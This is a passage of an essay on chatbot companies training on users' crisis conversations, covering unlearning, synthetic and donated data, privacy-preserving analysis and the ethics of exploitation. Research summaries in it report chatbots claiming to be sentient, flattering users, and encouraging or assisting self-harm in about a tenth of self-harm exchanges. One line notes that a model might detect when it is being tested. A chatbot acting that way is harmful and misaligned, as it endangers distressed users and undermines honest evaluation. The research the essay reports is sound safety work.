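Some evidence is reassuring. For *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records*, researchers checked 500 de-identified Chinese psychiatric records by hand and found only seven remaining details that might indirectly identify someone. Ford and colleagues know of no patient who has been re-identified or harmed through shared British health data. They consider the risk very low when approved researchers work inside a secure system that stops them from bringing in other data. These safeguards matter as much as removing names. An AI company could adopt them for its stored logs, but they would not stop a public chatbot from repeating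 passages it had learned from those logs.

### Taking a conversation back out of a model

Suppose Maya asks the company to remove her conversation after the company has trained a model on it. The company can delete the transcript, but the model doesn't store her conversation separately. Training on her words slightly changed parameters that billions of other passages also changed, and nobody can work out her share and subtract it. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without her conversation, but for a large chatbot, doing that for every request would be extremely expensive.

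Machine unlearning is a cheaper substitute. It adjusts a trained model to make it less likely to produce chosen material, while leaving its other behavior mostly unchanged. Szep and colleagues applied one such method to thousands of names, then tested whether the models leaked other names. In tests that sampled many answers to each prompt, this method and a similar one that rewards the model for withholding personal details did considerably better than the alternatives. Differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single training example, did better on some other measures.

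Unlearning can therefore make a model less likely to reveal names in general. These results don't show that it can remove one person's story, which a model might reproduce in other words. A successful test also shows only that the prompts tested no longer retrieve the material. Researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten material by compressing a model or training it a little further.

Ordinary further training does not reliably erase text either. Li and colleagues found that after developers fine-tuned a medical model for a new task, it still reproduced most of the passages it had memorized. Wei and colleagues' models did forget text they had seen early in training, but only after much longer training.

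To make the model unlearn Maya's conversation, the company also has to find the conversation, which may be impossible once the chat has been separated from her account. If the company has released the model for anyone to download, it cannot change the copies that other people hold.

### Do people hold back?

Storage and training could also harm people by deterring them from writing at all. Ford and colleagues report that members of a British citizens' jury worried that patients would tell doctors less if they thought their data was insecure. A US survey from the early 2010s provides some evidence that this happens. About one adult in eight reported having withheld information from a health care provider because of privacy or security concerns.

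A 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues is closer to a chatbot user's situation. People answered personal questions from a character on a screen. Those who believed a computer controlled the character were less afraid to disclose things, and showed more sadness, than those who believed a person controlled it. Some distressed users may therefore confide in a chatbot because they assume no person is involved, and might say less if they knew a contractor could read the conversation.

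However, publicity about privacy has not visibly driven people away. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned in 2025 that a court could force the company to hand over users' most sensitive chats, yet ChatGPT's weekly users grew by about a quarter between October 2025 and September 2026. But total use does not measure what people leave out or how many heard the warning. Those with the most to lose, such as a woman hiding from a violent partner or a parent who fears losing custody, could stop confiding in ChatGPT without noticeably changing the total.

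None of this evidence isolates the effect of training. A company could measure it by clearly promising some users that it will neither keep nor train on their conversations, giving others its usual terms, and comparing how many in each group disclose suicidal thoughts. The comparison would require only counts, so no one would have to read the messages.

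## Can models learn the same things without taking conversations by default?

If a company trained on crisis conversations only when the person had agreed, it would need other ways to learn how people like Maya talk and what helps them. Researchers have tried paying clinicians to write conversations, having AI models imitate users, asking people to donate their logs, and analyzing logs on closed servers and publishing only summaries. Some of these methods still need real conversations.

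### Conversations written by clinicians and actors

A developer can pay people who are familiar with crisis conversations to write examples. Licensed clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of 718 English conversations about suicide and self-harm for *DistressBench*, a test that Rein, Oathout and colleagues published in October 2026. The conversations cover 23 kinds of situation, including planning a suicide, the aftermath of an attempt, and psychosis. The user sends one message in 299 of them and three in nearly all the rest. The writers aimed for imperfect grammar, sudden changes of mood, and hints instead of clinical terms.

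Each conversation has its own checklist of 6 to 20 things a good reply should do, weighted from 1 to 20 by importance. The score is

score = total weight of the items the reply meets / total weight of all the items

If a reply meets items weighted 20 and 10 but misses a third weighted 10, it scores 75%. An AI model drafted most of the checklists from the clinicians' notes. The clinicians then reworded 88.5% of the drafted items and added 1,731 of their own. Three AI judges decide by majority vote whether a reply meets each item, and they agreed with the clinicians slightly more often than the clinicians agreed with one another.

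Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest of 25 leading models, at 88.4%, and the median model scored 71.4%. The clinicians' own replies scored 98.7%, though the clinicians could see the checklist. The models rarely wrote anything harmful, but the median model met only 46% of the criteria for calming the situation. Even when a model had clearly recognized the crisis, it missed at least one recommended step toward getting help 35.3% of the time. In a sample of 200 conversations with a missed step, the model still offered some route to human help in 94.5%. One model returned no text in 34% of the conversations about escalating distress but in under 1% of those about planning suicide.

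Developers can fix all of these failures without reading any user's conversations. Rein and colleagues do not license the test for training, because a model trained on it would score well whether or not it had improved. But clinicians can write separate training material, as OpenAI's clinicians did when they supplied ideal answers.

This method misses whatever the writers did not think of. A clinician would probably not have invented the private code of symbols and colors that one Ash user taught the chatbot. The scripts are also fixed, so the "user" never reacts to a bad reply. Three messages are too few to show danger that builds over weeks. A companion set of 20 conversations, each about 40 exchanges long, suggests that length matters. Eighteen contained at least one serious lapse, most often flattery, though the testers were trying to provoke failures and used only one model. Writing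 the scripts also exposes contributors to distressing material, although they are paid, can refuse a task and have access to support.

Role-play adds a second person who can react. *Transition-Matrix Regularization for Next Dialogue Act Prediction in Counselling Conversations* (Rudolph, Steigerwald and Albrecht, 2026) used 76 German conversations in which social science students played clients and counselors. Because the students agreed to research use and no real clients took part, the team could publish complete conversations, which a crisis line could hardly do. The researchers trained models to predict what a speaker would do next, such as describe a problem or ask about it.

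But messages such as "My child is taking drugs" came from students taking a course, not from frightened parents. The collection is also small for a task with 60 categories, some of them rare. The researchers tried to fill the gaps with examples written by a language model, but these did not improve the BERT-based models (small models that classify text).

### Does synthetic data remove the need for real data?

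A synthetic conversation costs almost nothing because a general chatbot can play the distressed user, but the user it plays is unusually cooperative. When Zhu and colleagues had models such as GPT-4o imitate people talking to Slingshot's chatbot Ash, the imitations resisted less than real users did and exposed fewer of Ash's failures, so a developer who relied on them would overestimate how good its chatbot is.

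This is why Slingshot trained its simulator on real sessions. The company first fine-tuned a model with 70 billion parameters to write a user's next message, given the conversation so far and background on that user. The simulator then produced whole sessions, and a second model, called a discriminator, learned to distinguish them from real ones. After each user message, the discriminator estimates the probability *p* that the session is real. The message's reward is

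r = log(p after / (1 − p after)) − log(p before / (1 − p before))

A message that raises *p* from 40% to 60% scores 0.81, and one that lowers it from 60% to 40% scores −0.81. The simulator writes eight alternatives for the messages that did most to reveal it as a simulator, and training moves it toward the most convincing ones. Slingshot then trains a new discriminator on the improved simulator's sessions and repeats the process. The method is called DIAL, short for Direct Iterative Adversarial Learning.

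Team members who saw a real and a simulated session side by side picked the real one 67% of the time before the three rounds and 55% afterward, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The simulator also became better at predicting failures. Across 14 versions of the chatbot, failure rates with the second-round simulator correlated at 0.82 with failure rates among real users, compared with 0.48 when GPT-4o played the user. Fourteen versions is a small sample, but the difference is large enough to help a company choose which version to release.

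DIAL therefore still needs real data, but to train the simulator rather than the chatbot. The simulator is convincing because it learned how people write from real sessions. It may pose a greater risk of memorization than a chatbot trained on clinicians' replies, because it learns to produce the users' own words.

Training a simulator still requires real conversations, but they can come from people who agreed to share them. Ash's users had opted in to research when they signed up, and an ethics board at New York University approved the study. Once enough people have agreed, a simulator trained on their sessions can be used in any number of tests without drawing on anyone else's. Fairly few sessions may be enough. Before the adversarial rounds, a simulator trained on 10,000 sessions scored 0.936 on MAUVE, a measure of how closely two collections of text resemble each other, and one trained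 on 160,000 scored 0.944. A chatbot company with hundreds of millions of users could plausibly find 10,000 who are willing.

Two problems remain. First, a simulator can resemble users overall and still misrepresent rare crises. Zhu and colleagues found that plain imitation reproduced common patterns at the expense of unusual ones. The adversarial rounds recovered much of the variety, though the simulator still repeated phrases more than people do. Second, users consented at sign-up, before any crisis arose.

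Other synthetic collections borrow from real people less directly. *LONGCOUNSEL-8* (Li, He and Wu, 2026) presents 7,749 synthetic series of five counseling sessions each, with clients' backgrounds taken from real cases, depression scores from a long-term study, and the length and form of each turn from real counseling. An AI judge could still tell excerpts of these sessions apart from real counseling 69% to 74% of the time, compared with 83% for two earlier synthetic collections. The simulated clients' symptoms come from the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire that leaves out the PHQ-9's question about thoughts of self-harm. A developer could use these sessions to test whether software notices worsening depression, but they would be a poor test of how it handles suicidal thinking.

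### Donation after the event

People can also give their logs to researchers once a crisis is over. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examined the logs of 19 people who believed that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. A team from Stanford and other institutions recruited participants through an online survey from September 2025 to January 2026, publicized on social media, through public announcements and by word of mouth. Journalists referred some participants. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support organization for people harmed by chatbots, which had identifying details removed before the researchers saw the logs.

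The logs contained 391,562 messages, too many to read closely, so an AI model labelled them and the researchers checked a sample. All 19 people wrote as though the chatbot were sentient, and in all but one log the chatbot claimed feelings or otherwise implied that it was sentient. After either side expressed romantic interest, conversations went on more than twice as long as they otherwise did. The researchers confirmed 69 messages about suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%.

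These correlations come from people chosen because something had gone wrong, so they can't show how often that happens or what caused it. But some participants did things a writer might never have invented, such as devising rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot's personality from one session to the next and to check that it was still the same one.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from the chat logs of 18 donors. The researchers give a model a real conversation up to one of the user's messages, and another AI model judges its reply. The test uses 589 such histories, most about 20 messages long. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which a model failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Tests with three-message scripts are too short to show this increase.

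Long histories are also the hardest to share. Moore and colleagues found that they could not reliably de-identify them and do not release them. For the short histories, software replaced names and other identifiers, and eight people then checked the results by hand. The paper is inconsistent about whether other researchers can obtain these short histories. De-identification left traces that might allow a model to detect that it was being tested, such as invented names with professional titles in casual chats.

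Donation gives the clearest consent of any method that uses real logs, but it misses many people. A man who still believes that his chatbot is conscious has no reason to answer a survey about harm. Someone who deleted her chats out of shame can't donate them. The 2026 study excluded non-English logs, and only four participants supplied details such as their age and gender. It also did not cover people whom a chatbot helped through a crisis, though a developer needs to learn from them too.

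Users who have died are the hardest to include. One of the 19 people in the study had died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. Relatives had submitted some of the study's logs, and after a user dies, they may be the only people who can. But they need access to the account, and the user may have been hiding the conversation from them, as Sophie Rottenberg did. A company could let users record in advance whether researchers may have their logs after they die, much as people register as organ donors. But most of the users who recorded a choice would be people who had thought about dying while they were well.

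The Stanford-led team wants companies to share anonymized records of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers through secure repositories. These records would include people who never volunteer, but researchers would be using conversations that nobody had offered.

### Supervised access

Crisis lines already give researchers this kind of access. With an ethics board's approval, Nguyen and colleagues studied Crisis Text Line conversations from January 2015 to October 2020, using records from which the charity had redacted personal details. They cannot share the data, and they had to run every model internally, so they could not use the outside AI services that much recent research uses. Gong and colleagues signed a data use agreement for their study of grief, processed the conversations locally, and paraphrased the excerpts they published.

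These restrictions limit which models researchers can use. Gong and colleagues chose one with 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on their own machines. In one message, a texter writing in African American Language described feeling alone and said that only their son understood. The model labelled the message "hopeful", apparently because of the word about understanding. The researchers think such errors were too few to alter their overall findings, and a larger model might have made the same mistake. But the agreement prevented them from sending the message to a commercial model to find out.

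Outsiders also cannot repeat the analysis. This matters because one of Nguyen's co-authors works for Crisis Text Line, which owns the data.

A chatbot company could move its crisis conversations to a server like this, let an outside board approve each project, and train a safety classifier there. To be useful, the classifier would have to run outside the server, and it might retain traces of its training text, though this risk is much smaller than with a chatbot. Moving the conversations to a closed server also wouldn't mean that users had consented. The texters in these studies had received a link to terms, and Loris also had a data agreement.

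### Summaries instead of transcripts

For some purposes nobody needs to read a conversation. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to find out how people use Claude. It works in five steps:

1. An AI model reads each conversation and writes down features such as its topic, leaving out private details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar topics.
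3. The system discards any group that comes from too few accounts or contains too few conversations.
4. Another model writes a title and a short summary for each remaining group.
5. A final model checks the summaries and removes any that still contain private information.

Clio might group Maya's conversation with several hundred others under a heading like "seek support after losing a job". Anthropic says that its employees can't see the raw conversations through Clio. In a test on 19,476 artificial chats, Clio recovered the true mix of topics with 94% accuracy. An audit of results from 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the summaries. Analyzing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

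Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes the pilot in which Anthropic ran the system, since renamed Anthropic Insights, for three outside research groups. Each study drew on about 250,000 conversations, and Anthropic staff checked every group's summary before passing it on. The protection is good but not absolute. Auditors hired by Anthropic for the pilot could not identify any users, but *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that a determined attacker could extract medical details from artificial chats in a local copy of the system.

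Clio's protection for individuals also hides rare problems. If one conversation in 300 involves severe vulnerability, as Sharma and colleagues found, a sample of 250,000 would contain about 830 such conversations. With a minimum group size of 50, common situations such as job loss might appear, but a new danger that affected 30 people would not. A summary also leaves out wording and timing. It can show that people often mention being a burden, but not how Maya put it or how many messages passed before she mentioned dying.

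A company can use this method to decide what to teach a model. Willison quotes a member of Anthropic's team explaining how Clio's findings helped make Claude refuse fewer harmless requests. The company looked at the topics, hired people to write new examples in those areas, and generated synthetic ones. "We're not using the actual conversations," the person said. When Anthropic introduced Clio, it did not train on users' chats by default, so it had found a way to learn from them indirectly before it changed the default in 2025. Needless refusals are easier to fix than poor replies to a suicidal user, but clinicians could work from summaries in the same way.

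### Differential privacy

Clio's safeguards rest on tests, which can miss things. Differential privacy instead puts a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on any one record. Suppose an analysis *M*, which includes some deliberate randomness, runs on a collection *D* that contains Maya's conversation, or on *D′*, the same collection without it. The analysis is differentially private if, for every possible set of results *S*,

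P(M(D) falls in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) falls in S)

and the same holds with *D* and *D′* exchanged. In plain words, anyone who sees the result would have been almost as likely to see it if Maya had never written. The number ε, epsilon, sets what "almost" means. With ε = 0.1, including her conversation can make a result at most 1.11 times as likely. With ε = 1 the limit is 2.7 times, and with ε = 5 it is 148 times, which is little protection. A company that advertises differential privacy without disclosing its ε has therefore told users very little.

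Accuracy suffers most for rare cases. Published counts are often protected by adding random noise with an average size of 1/ε, which is 10 when ε = 0.1. If 10,000 conversations mention insomnia, an error of 10 does not matter. If eight mention a new method of self-harm, the published number could easily be zero or 20. Training works similarly, in that the developer limits how much any one example can change the model and then adds noise. The model can still learn that "I want to die" signals danger, because thousands of people write it, but it may never learn a warning sign that appears in only a handful of conversations. Collecting more data helps only if it includes more examples of the rare sign.

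Tamkin and colleagues did not use differential privacy in Clio because it is difficult to apply to detailed written summaries. *Urania* (2025) presents a system that applies it by grouping conversations with a differentially private method and limiting what the summaries can draw on, with some loss of quality. Google has used this system on real conversations to study what people ask its Nano Banana image tool to make. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), which reports that work, claims the privacy guarantee makes it "impossible" for the model to reveal sensitive data. This overstates the guarantee, which limits probabilities and allows some leakage whenever ε is above zero.

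*Urania* also protects each conversation separately, which leaves someone who confides in a chatbot every night with weaker protection overall. If each conversation has a guarantee of ε = 0.1, the guarantee for 30 of them together weakens to ε = 3, and a result could be 20 times as likely because her conversations were included. Protecting everything a person has written would require more noise, which would hide still more of the rare cases.

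### Using the methods together

These methods offset some of each other's weaknesses. A company could use summaries to find the situations its chatbot handles badly, pay clinicians to write conversations with good replies for those situations, and train the chatbot on what they write. It could then test the retrained chatbot with a simulator built from sessions whose users opted in, and check it against long donated logs. Only the summaries would draw on conversations that users had not offered, and the chatbot would not train on any real conversations with distressed users.

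Such a company would still learn slowly about dangers that are new, rare or confined to people who never donate. Training on everyone's conversations by default might teach it about some of these sooner, but only if there are enough examples for a model to learn from and someone can recognize the danger and write a better reply.

| Method | Consent | Privacy | Realism | Suitable uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
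| Clinician-written or role-played conversations | Writers and actors agree | Very strong, since no user's words are involved | Limited to what the writers can imagine | Tests, classifier examples, general training |
| Synthetic conversations from a general chatbot | No new consent from users | Strong | Users are too cooperative | Early tests, extra examples of rare situations |
| Simulator trained on real sessions | Opt-in, usually before any crisis | Moderate, since it may repeat users' words | High overall, uncertain for rare crises | Comparing chatbots before release |
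| Donated logs | Explicit and after the event; relatives may decide for the dead | Moderate, since long logs are hard to de-identify | Very high, but donors are few and unusual | Finding new harms, building tests |
| Supervised access | Often only acceptance of terms | Strong while the data stays on the server | Very high | Research, measurement, safety classifiers |
| Summaries, as in Clio | Usually only acceptance of terms | Strong in tests, with no formal guarantee | Real topics without wording, timing or rare cases | Measurement, deciding what clinicians should write |
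| Differential privacy | None by itself | A formal limit that depends on ε | Common patterns survive and rare ones fade | Published statistics, training on common patterns |

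## Is it exploitation to learn from people in distress?

If a company can learn most of what it needs from people who agree to help, it needs a good reason to train on everyone else's crisis conversations by default. Critics call that practice exploitation. The company's deal with Maya could exploit her even if it can truthfully reply that she accepted its terms, received a kind answer and a helpline number, and paid nothing.

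### How a deal can exploit someone who gains from it

In the moral sense, exploiting people means taking unfair advantage of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives the example of a seller who charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water. She agrees and ends up better off than if the seller had never appeared, but worse off than if he had charged a fair price.

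Philosophers disagree about what makes a price fair. A fair price can't just be one that splits the gains equally. If the hiker values her life at $1 million, she gets 99.9% of the combined gains from the sale, so by that standard she would be exploiting the seller.

Alan Wertheimer's standard for a fair exchange is the price that a competitive market would set if neither side lacked information or was under undue pressure. Robert Goodin argues that we have a duty to protect vulnerable people, whatever made them vulnerable, and that exploiters press their advantage when they should hold back. Ruth Sample sees exploitation as a failure of respect, in which exploiters neglect what a person needs, profit from an injustice she has suffered, or trade in something that nobody should treat as a commodity.

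Benjamin Ferguson adds the condition that exploiters believe, or ought to believe, that their gains wrong the other person. In *Exploitation's grounding problem*, he also challenges the widespread view that exploitation is wrong because it is unfair.

### What would be a fair exchange with Maya?

Maya got a reply when few people were awake to give one. Leibowicz and Saltz (2026) point out in *How Collaboration Can Enable Action on AI and Mental Health* that a chatbot may be some people's main or only source of mental health support. The company got a rare and instructive conversation. One conversation among billions is probably worth very little, so a fair payment might be a few cents, and the reply was worth far more than that to Maya.

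Underpayment is therefore a weak complaint. A better one is that she unknowingly took on a risk of exposure, on terms that the company wrote and she was in no state to examine.

Wertheimer's test can cover those terms as well as the price. Under the test, fair terms are those that people like Maya would accept if they understood the use and were under no pressure. Some would agree for nothing. WildChat's users knowingly gave researchers their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT, so an open trade can be fair. Others would refuse. In one German survey, two-thirds of people said they would refuse to give a technology company their health data. Because informed people differ so much, a company can't work out the fair terms for Maya without asking her.

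A company might answer that it treats Maya's words as it treats everyone's, and that many honest businesses earn money from misfortune. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski makes a similar point about a builder who charges the normal price to rebuild a house that an arsonist burned down. The builder profits from the crime without exploiting the owner. But the owner knows what the builder is charging. Under the same terms, Maya also has more to lose than someone asking about a spreadsheet if a stranger reads the conversation.

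Goodin's account is less favorable to the company. It implies that the company exploited Maya if it used her distress to gain an advantage it would otherwise have had to ask for, even though it did nothing to cause that distress and its reply was generous. Sample's account raises a further problem. Many people confide in chatbots because they can't find or afford a therapist. If that lack of care is unjust, a company that collects their conversations benefits from the injustice, although it also gives them some help that nobody else is offering.

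The company's best defense in this literature is the nonworseness claim. On this view, if you have every right not to deal with someone, then dealing with her can't be worse than leaving her alone, as long as she consents, you both gain and no one else suffers. Most theorists of exploitation doubt the claim, since it would excuse the seller in the desert. Even if it is true, it offers little support to a company that trains on crisis conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic already answer people who have opted out of training, so the alternative to training on Maya's conversation is to answer her without training on it, rather than to leave her alone. Maya also wrote about her family, who did not consent to the training.

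The political philosopher Allen Wood warns that banning exploitative deals can leave vulnerable people with something worse. Leibowicz and Saltz similarly worry that chatbots that refuse to discuss mental health could abandon people in a crisis. These are good reasons to let chatbots answer Maya, but not to train on what she wrote.

### Does Maya owe the next person her help?

The charge of exploitation would be much weaker if Maya had a duty to share her conversation. Someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond must wade in, because it takes little effort and a life is at stake. Philosophers call this the duty of easy rescue. Maya might have a similar duty if sharing her conversation could help a company recognize the next suicidal person and placed almost no burden on her.

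The best-known argument of this kind about medicine comes from the bioethicist John Harris, in *Scientific Research Is a Moral Duty* (2005). He argues that research prevents serious harm, so people should support it when the burden on them is reasonable. He also argues that nearly everyone has benefited from vaccines and antibiotics that depended on earlier volunteers, and that it is unfair to accept such benefits without contributing. He compares research to jury service, which British citizens must perform if called. He thinks compulsory participation could be justified in principle, but only as a last resort.

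Harris also argues that when researchers don't know what someone would want, they should presume that she would want to do the right thing. That could support an opt-out rule, under which a company presumes that Maya would be glad to help.

Maya might object that a paying subscriber has already contributed. Chan and Harris (2008), in *Free Riders and Pious Sons*, answer a similar objection about taxes. They argue that beachgoers who have all paid for a lifeguard must still help a drowning swimmer if the lifeguard has wandered off. If research needs participants as well as money, paying doesn't fulfil a subscriber's obligation to contribute.

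But Harris attaches conditions that count against the companies. He writes that the duty to take part in research is "not a duty to enable industry to profit from moral commitment", and requires that the benefits of research be shared. He would include people who can't consent only when the research can't be done without them. Chan and Harris add that once enough people have come forward, nobody else is obliged to. Slingshot's simulator did nearly as well with 10,000 sessions as with many more, so a company should ask for volunteers before claiming that anyone has a duty to share their conversations.

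Other philosophers dispute the duty itself. *Participation in biomedical research is an imperfect moral duty*, a response to Harris, argues that his principles show only that people should help others in some way, and leave them free to choose when and how. Someone who volunteers on a helpline might then have done her part. Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian (2016), in *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*, apply the duty of easy rescue to sharing medical records, which is closer to sharing chat logs than joining a drug trial is. Ploug (2020), in *In Defence of informed consent for health record research*, replies that no version of that duty obliges everyone to share their records, and that researchers must still get informed consent. Müller (2022), in *Is there a civic duty to support medical AI development*, examines the claim that people have a civic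 duty to share their records to help develop medical AI, a duty that would sometimes override the need for consent.

Schaefer, Emanuel and Wertheimer, in *The Obligation to Participate in Biomedical Research*, agree with Harris that people have a duty to take part in research, but reject his reasons. They think a general duty to do good demands too much, and they doubt the argument from fairness. A neighbor who won't help pay for a speed hump leaves the others with a bigger bill, but someone who stays out of a drug trial doesn't add to the burden on those already in it.

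They argue instead that medical knowledge is a public good. One person's use of it doesn't leave less for others, and keeping anyone from using it is impractical. Since everyone benefits, everyone should do their fair share to help produce it, unless they have a good reason not to.

This argument depends on researchers publishing what they learn. If a company discovered a new warning sign of suicide in its users' conversations and published it, every crisis line could use it. If the company instead kept a model on its own servers, offering free access would make it widely available, but the company could later charge for it, restrict it or withdraw it.

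Even if users had a duty to contribute their conversations, a company could not take them without consent. Schaefer and colleagues imagine that Robert has often lent Samantha his tools. She ought to lend him hers when he asks, but he may not take them without her consent. Wertheimer, who also wrote about fair prices, was one of the three, and he evidently saw no conflict between thinking that people should take part in research and insisting that researchers ask them.

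### Could a chatbot belong to a learning health system?

Hospitals have a stronger claim on their patients' records than Harris's general argument gives them. Faden, Kass and colleagues (2013), in *An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System*, set out rules for a health system that constantly studies its own work. They were responding to estimates that medical mistakes killed several hundred thousand Americans a year and that adult patients received only about half of the treatments that guidelines recommended.

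They argue that patients who benefit from what doctors learned from earlier patients should help doctors learn in turn. This duty covers low-risk activities, such as letting researchers review de-identified records, if the work is likely to improve care and the data is secure. It doesn't cover a trial of a new device, which needs each patient's informed consent. Patients can't fulfill this duty by paying their bills, because money can't replace what a hospital can learn from their cases.

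The framework extends to private hospitals and drug companies, so making a profit doesn't by itself rule out a chatbot company. But the patients' duty is only one of seven obligations, and Faden and colleagues consider all seven necessary. The table lists what each might mean for a chatbot company.

| Obligation in a learning health system | What it might mean for a chatbot company |
|---|---|
| Respect patients' rights and dignity | Tell users plainly which conversations it learns from, and why |
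| Respect clinicians' judgment | No close equivalent, since no clinician is treating the user |
| Give each patient the best care | Put a distressed user's interests ahead of keeping her in the app |
| Avoid risks and burdens unrelated to treatment | Limit who reads conversations and how long they are stored |
| Reduce unjust inequalities | Make sure that people who lack care gain from what they contribute |
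| Keep learning in order to improve care | Share findings with others who help people in crisis |
| Patients contribute to the learning | Users allow low-risk uses of their conversations |

A company that trains on crisis conversations by default relies on something like the last obligation. It may do some of what the other obligations require, such as publishing safety results, but it can stop whenever it likes. A hospital also owes its patients care whether or not their records are useful.

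The purpose of the learning matters too. Faden and colleagues cover only activities that aim to improve health care. Training a classifier to recognize suicidal messages could qualify if it brings people help sooner, but general training has too many other aims to qualify.

Crisis Text Line's use of old conversations to train its counselors fits the framework much better. The same charity answered both the earlier and later texters and earned nothing from the training. This helps explain why boyd still defends that use but regrets Loris's.

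Even in medicine, patients' duty to take part in research is controversial. In its 2013 announcement, *Experts Propose Overhaul of Ethics Oversight of Research*, The Hastings Center acknowledged that some commentators worried about obliging patients to take part, and that those commentators still found it useful to separate research from treatment.

### The norms of a private conversation

A patient expects her therapist to discuss her case with a supervisor but not with her employer. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum built a theory of privacy, called contextual integrity, on expectations like these. Under this theory, information flows properly when it follows the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. Nissenbaum judges a flow by who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is passed on.

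The theory explains why removing Maya's name doesn't answer every objection. She becomes harder to recognize, but her words still reach a new recipient for a new purpose. *Ethical and social reflections on the proposed European Health Data Space*, a commentary on the EU's plan for sharing medical records, notes that patients probably didn't expect their records to be used to train AI. It warns that donors could lose trust in biobanks if their data is used in ways they didn't agree to.

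A company could reply that chatbots are too new to have settled norms. Training on a conversation is a breach of confidence if a chatbot is like a therapist, but if it is like a search engine, people know, or should know, that the company uses what they type to improve the service. The companies' leaders don't consistently treat chatbots like search engines, though. In 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman warned that courts could obtain users' chats, and argued that conversations with AI should have the same privacy as conversations with a therapist, who wouldn't give transcripts to contractors to improve a product.

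Nissenbaum argues that a new flow of information can be acceptable even if it breaks existing norms, provided it serves the purposes of the setting and the values at stake at least as well as the old one. People go to a crisis service to get help, so using their messages to build software that moves the most endangered texters to the front of the queue has a good chance of passing this test, while using them to build customer service software would fail. Training general-purpose models is in between, and much depends on whether it improves help for people in distress, which nobody has shown.

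Users may also misunderstand their relationship with a chatbot. In 1982 the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and colleagues described the "therapeutic misconception" among psychiatric patients in clinical trials. Some patients believed that doctors had chosen a treatment to suit their needs when it had been assigned at random. They had signed consent forms but assumed that everything in the study was for their benefit. Someone who confides in a warm, attentive chatbot may similarly assume that the conversation exists only to help her and will stay private.

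A company can fairly say that most users know they are talking to software, and that some prefer it for that reason. The replies may also help them even if no one feels anything behind them. Users' more serious mistake is about confidentiality, because it affects what they reveal. The company designs the tone that encourages this mistake and could correct it with a sentence. If its classifier has also flagged a user as possibly suicidal, the company can hardly claim not to know that she may be vulnerable. By Ferguson's test, it should then realize that it may be wronging her.

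### Advertising to distressed users

Gross and van Kolfschooten (2026) argue in *Advertising to the distressed* that a chatbot company can infer people's emotional weaknesses from their conversations and sort them into categories such as "easily deflated". Advertisers could then reach these people when they are least able to resist. Someone who mentions insomnia might see advertisements for sleep supplements, and someone unhappy with their body might see them for cosmetic surgery or weight-loss programs. Such advertising could worsen the distress that led the person to the chatbot.

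Grok introduced advertising in August 2025, and ChatGPT began a trial in February 2026. But the policies that Gross and van Kolfschooten quote vary. Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, allows tailored advertising. Google may share non-identifying information with advertisers. The passage quoted from OpenAI's policy mentions vendors and service providers, not advertisers. Gross and van Kolfschooten describe what companies could do with signs of distress, but they don't document a case in which a chatbot company has used them to target someone. BetterHelp's use of its intake questionnaire shows that the danger is realistic, though BetterHelp was a therapy service, not a chatbot company.

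When OpenAI announced its trial, it promised not to sell users' data to advertisers and not to place advertisements near sensitive subjects such as mental health. These promises address part of the objection, but a rule about placement might not protect someone who talks about despair on Monday if the company uses that chat to choose the advertisement they see beside a recipe on Tuesday.

Advertising is a separate use from training, but it can affect how a company trains its models. A company that earns more when people stay longer has a reason to reward replies that keep them talking, and those may not be the replies that help a lonely or suicidal person. Distressed users therefore have grounds to worry about general training at a company that depends on advertising, even if no advertiser ever sees their words.

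### What the disagreement turns on

People would disagree much less about this if they knew more about how companies use crisis conversations, including who benefits. When a crisis line trains its triage software, the next person in danger may get an answer sooner. No one has measured how much general training helps distressed users, but the company keeps the improved model either way. It could share more of the gain by publishing what it learns, giving its classifiers to crisis services, or funding the services it refers people to. In 2022, boyd complained that big technology companies increasingly relied on Crisis Text Line to respond to people in crisis while contributing too little to offset the burden, and sometimes nothing. She believed they considered the traffic itself a sufficient gift.

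It is harder to establish whether a company acts for safety or for profit, and the answer may not matter much. Drug companies profit from medicines that save lives, and a safer chatbot may also be a better product. A more useful question is whether the company would make a binding promise to use crisis conversations only for safety. If it would refuse because the commercial uses are too valuable, safety isn't its only reason for wanting the conversations.

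A company also has to be able to keep such a promise. It can train a suicide classifier in a separate system and use it for nothing else. Shout's contract limited Crisis Text Line in a similar way, whereas Loris shows how easily data shared for one purpose can be used for another when nobody enforces the limit. When a company trains a general-purpose model, it can't separate safety from profit, because the same model serves every purpose. General training is therefore the use most open to the charge of exploitation, and the one for which a company most needs her permission.

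Most ChatGPT and Claude users lose nothing by refusing to let their conversations be used for training, which weakens the comparison with the hiker in the desert. But Gemini users who refuse give up their chat history, and Anthropic can override a refusal when a conversation is flagged for safety. The option to refuse also protects only people who know about it.

Companies could find out whether their defaults match what people want by choosing past users at random, waiting until any crisis is over, and asking each one plainly whether their conversations may be used for training, with neither answer already selected. If most said yes, the companies could reasonably claim that distressed users want to help one another. If most said no, the default would be taking something they would not have given.
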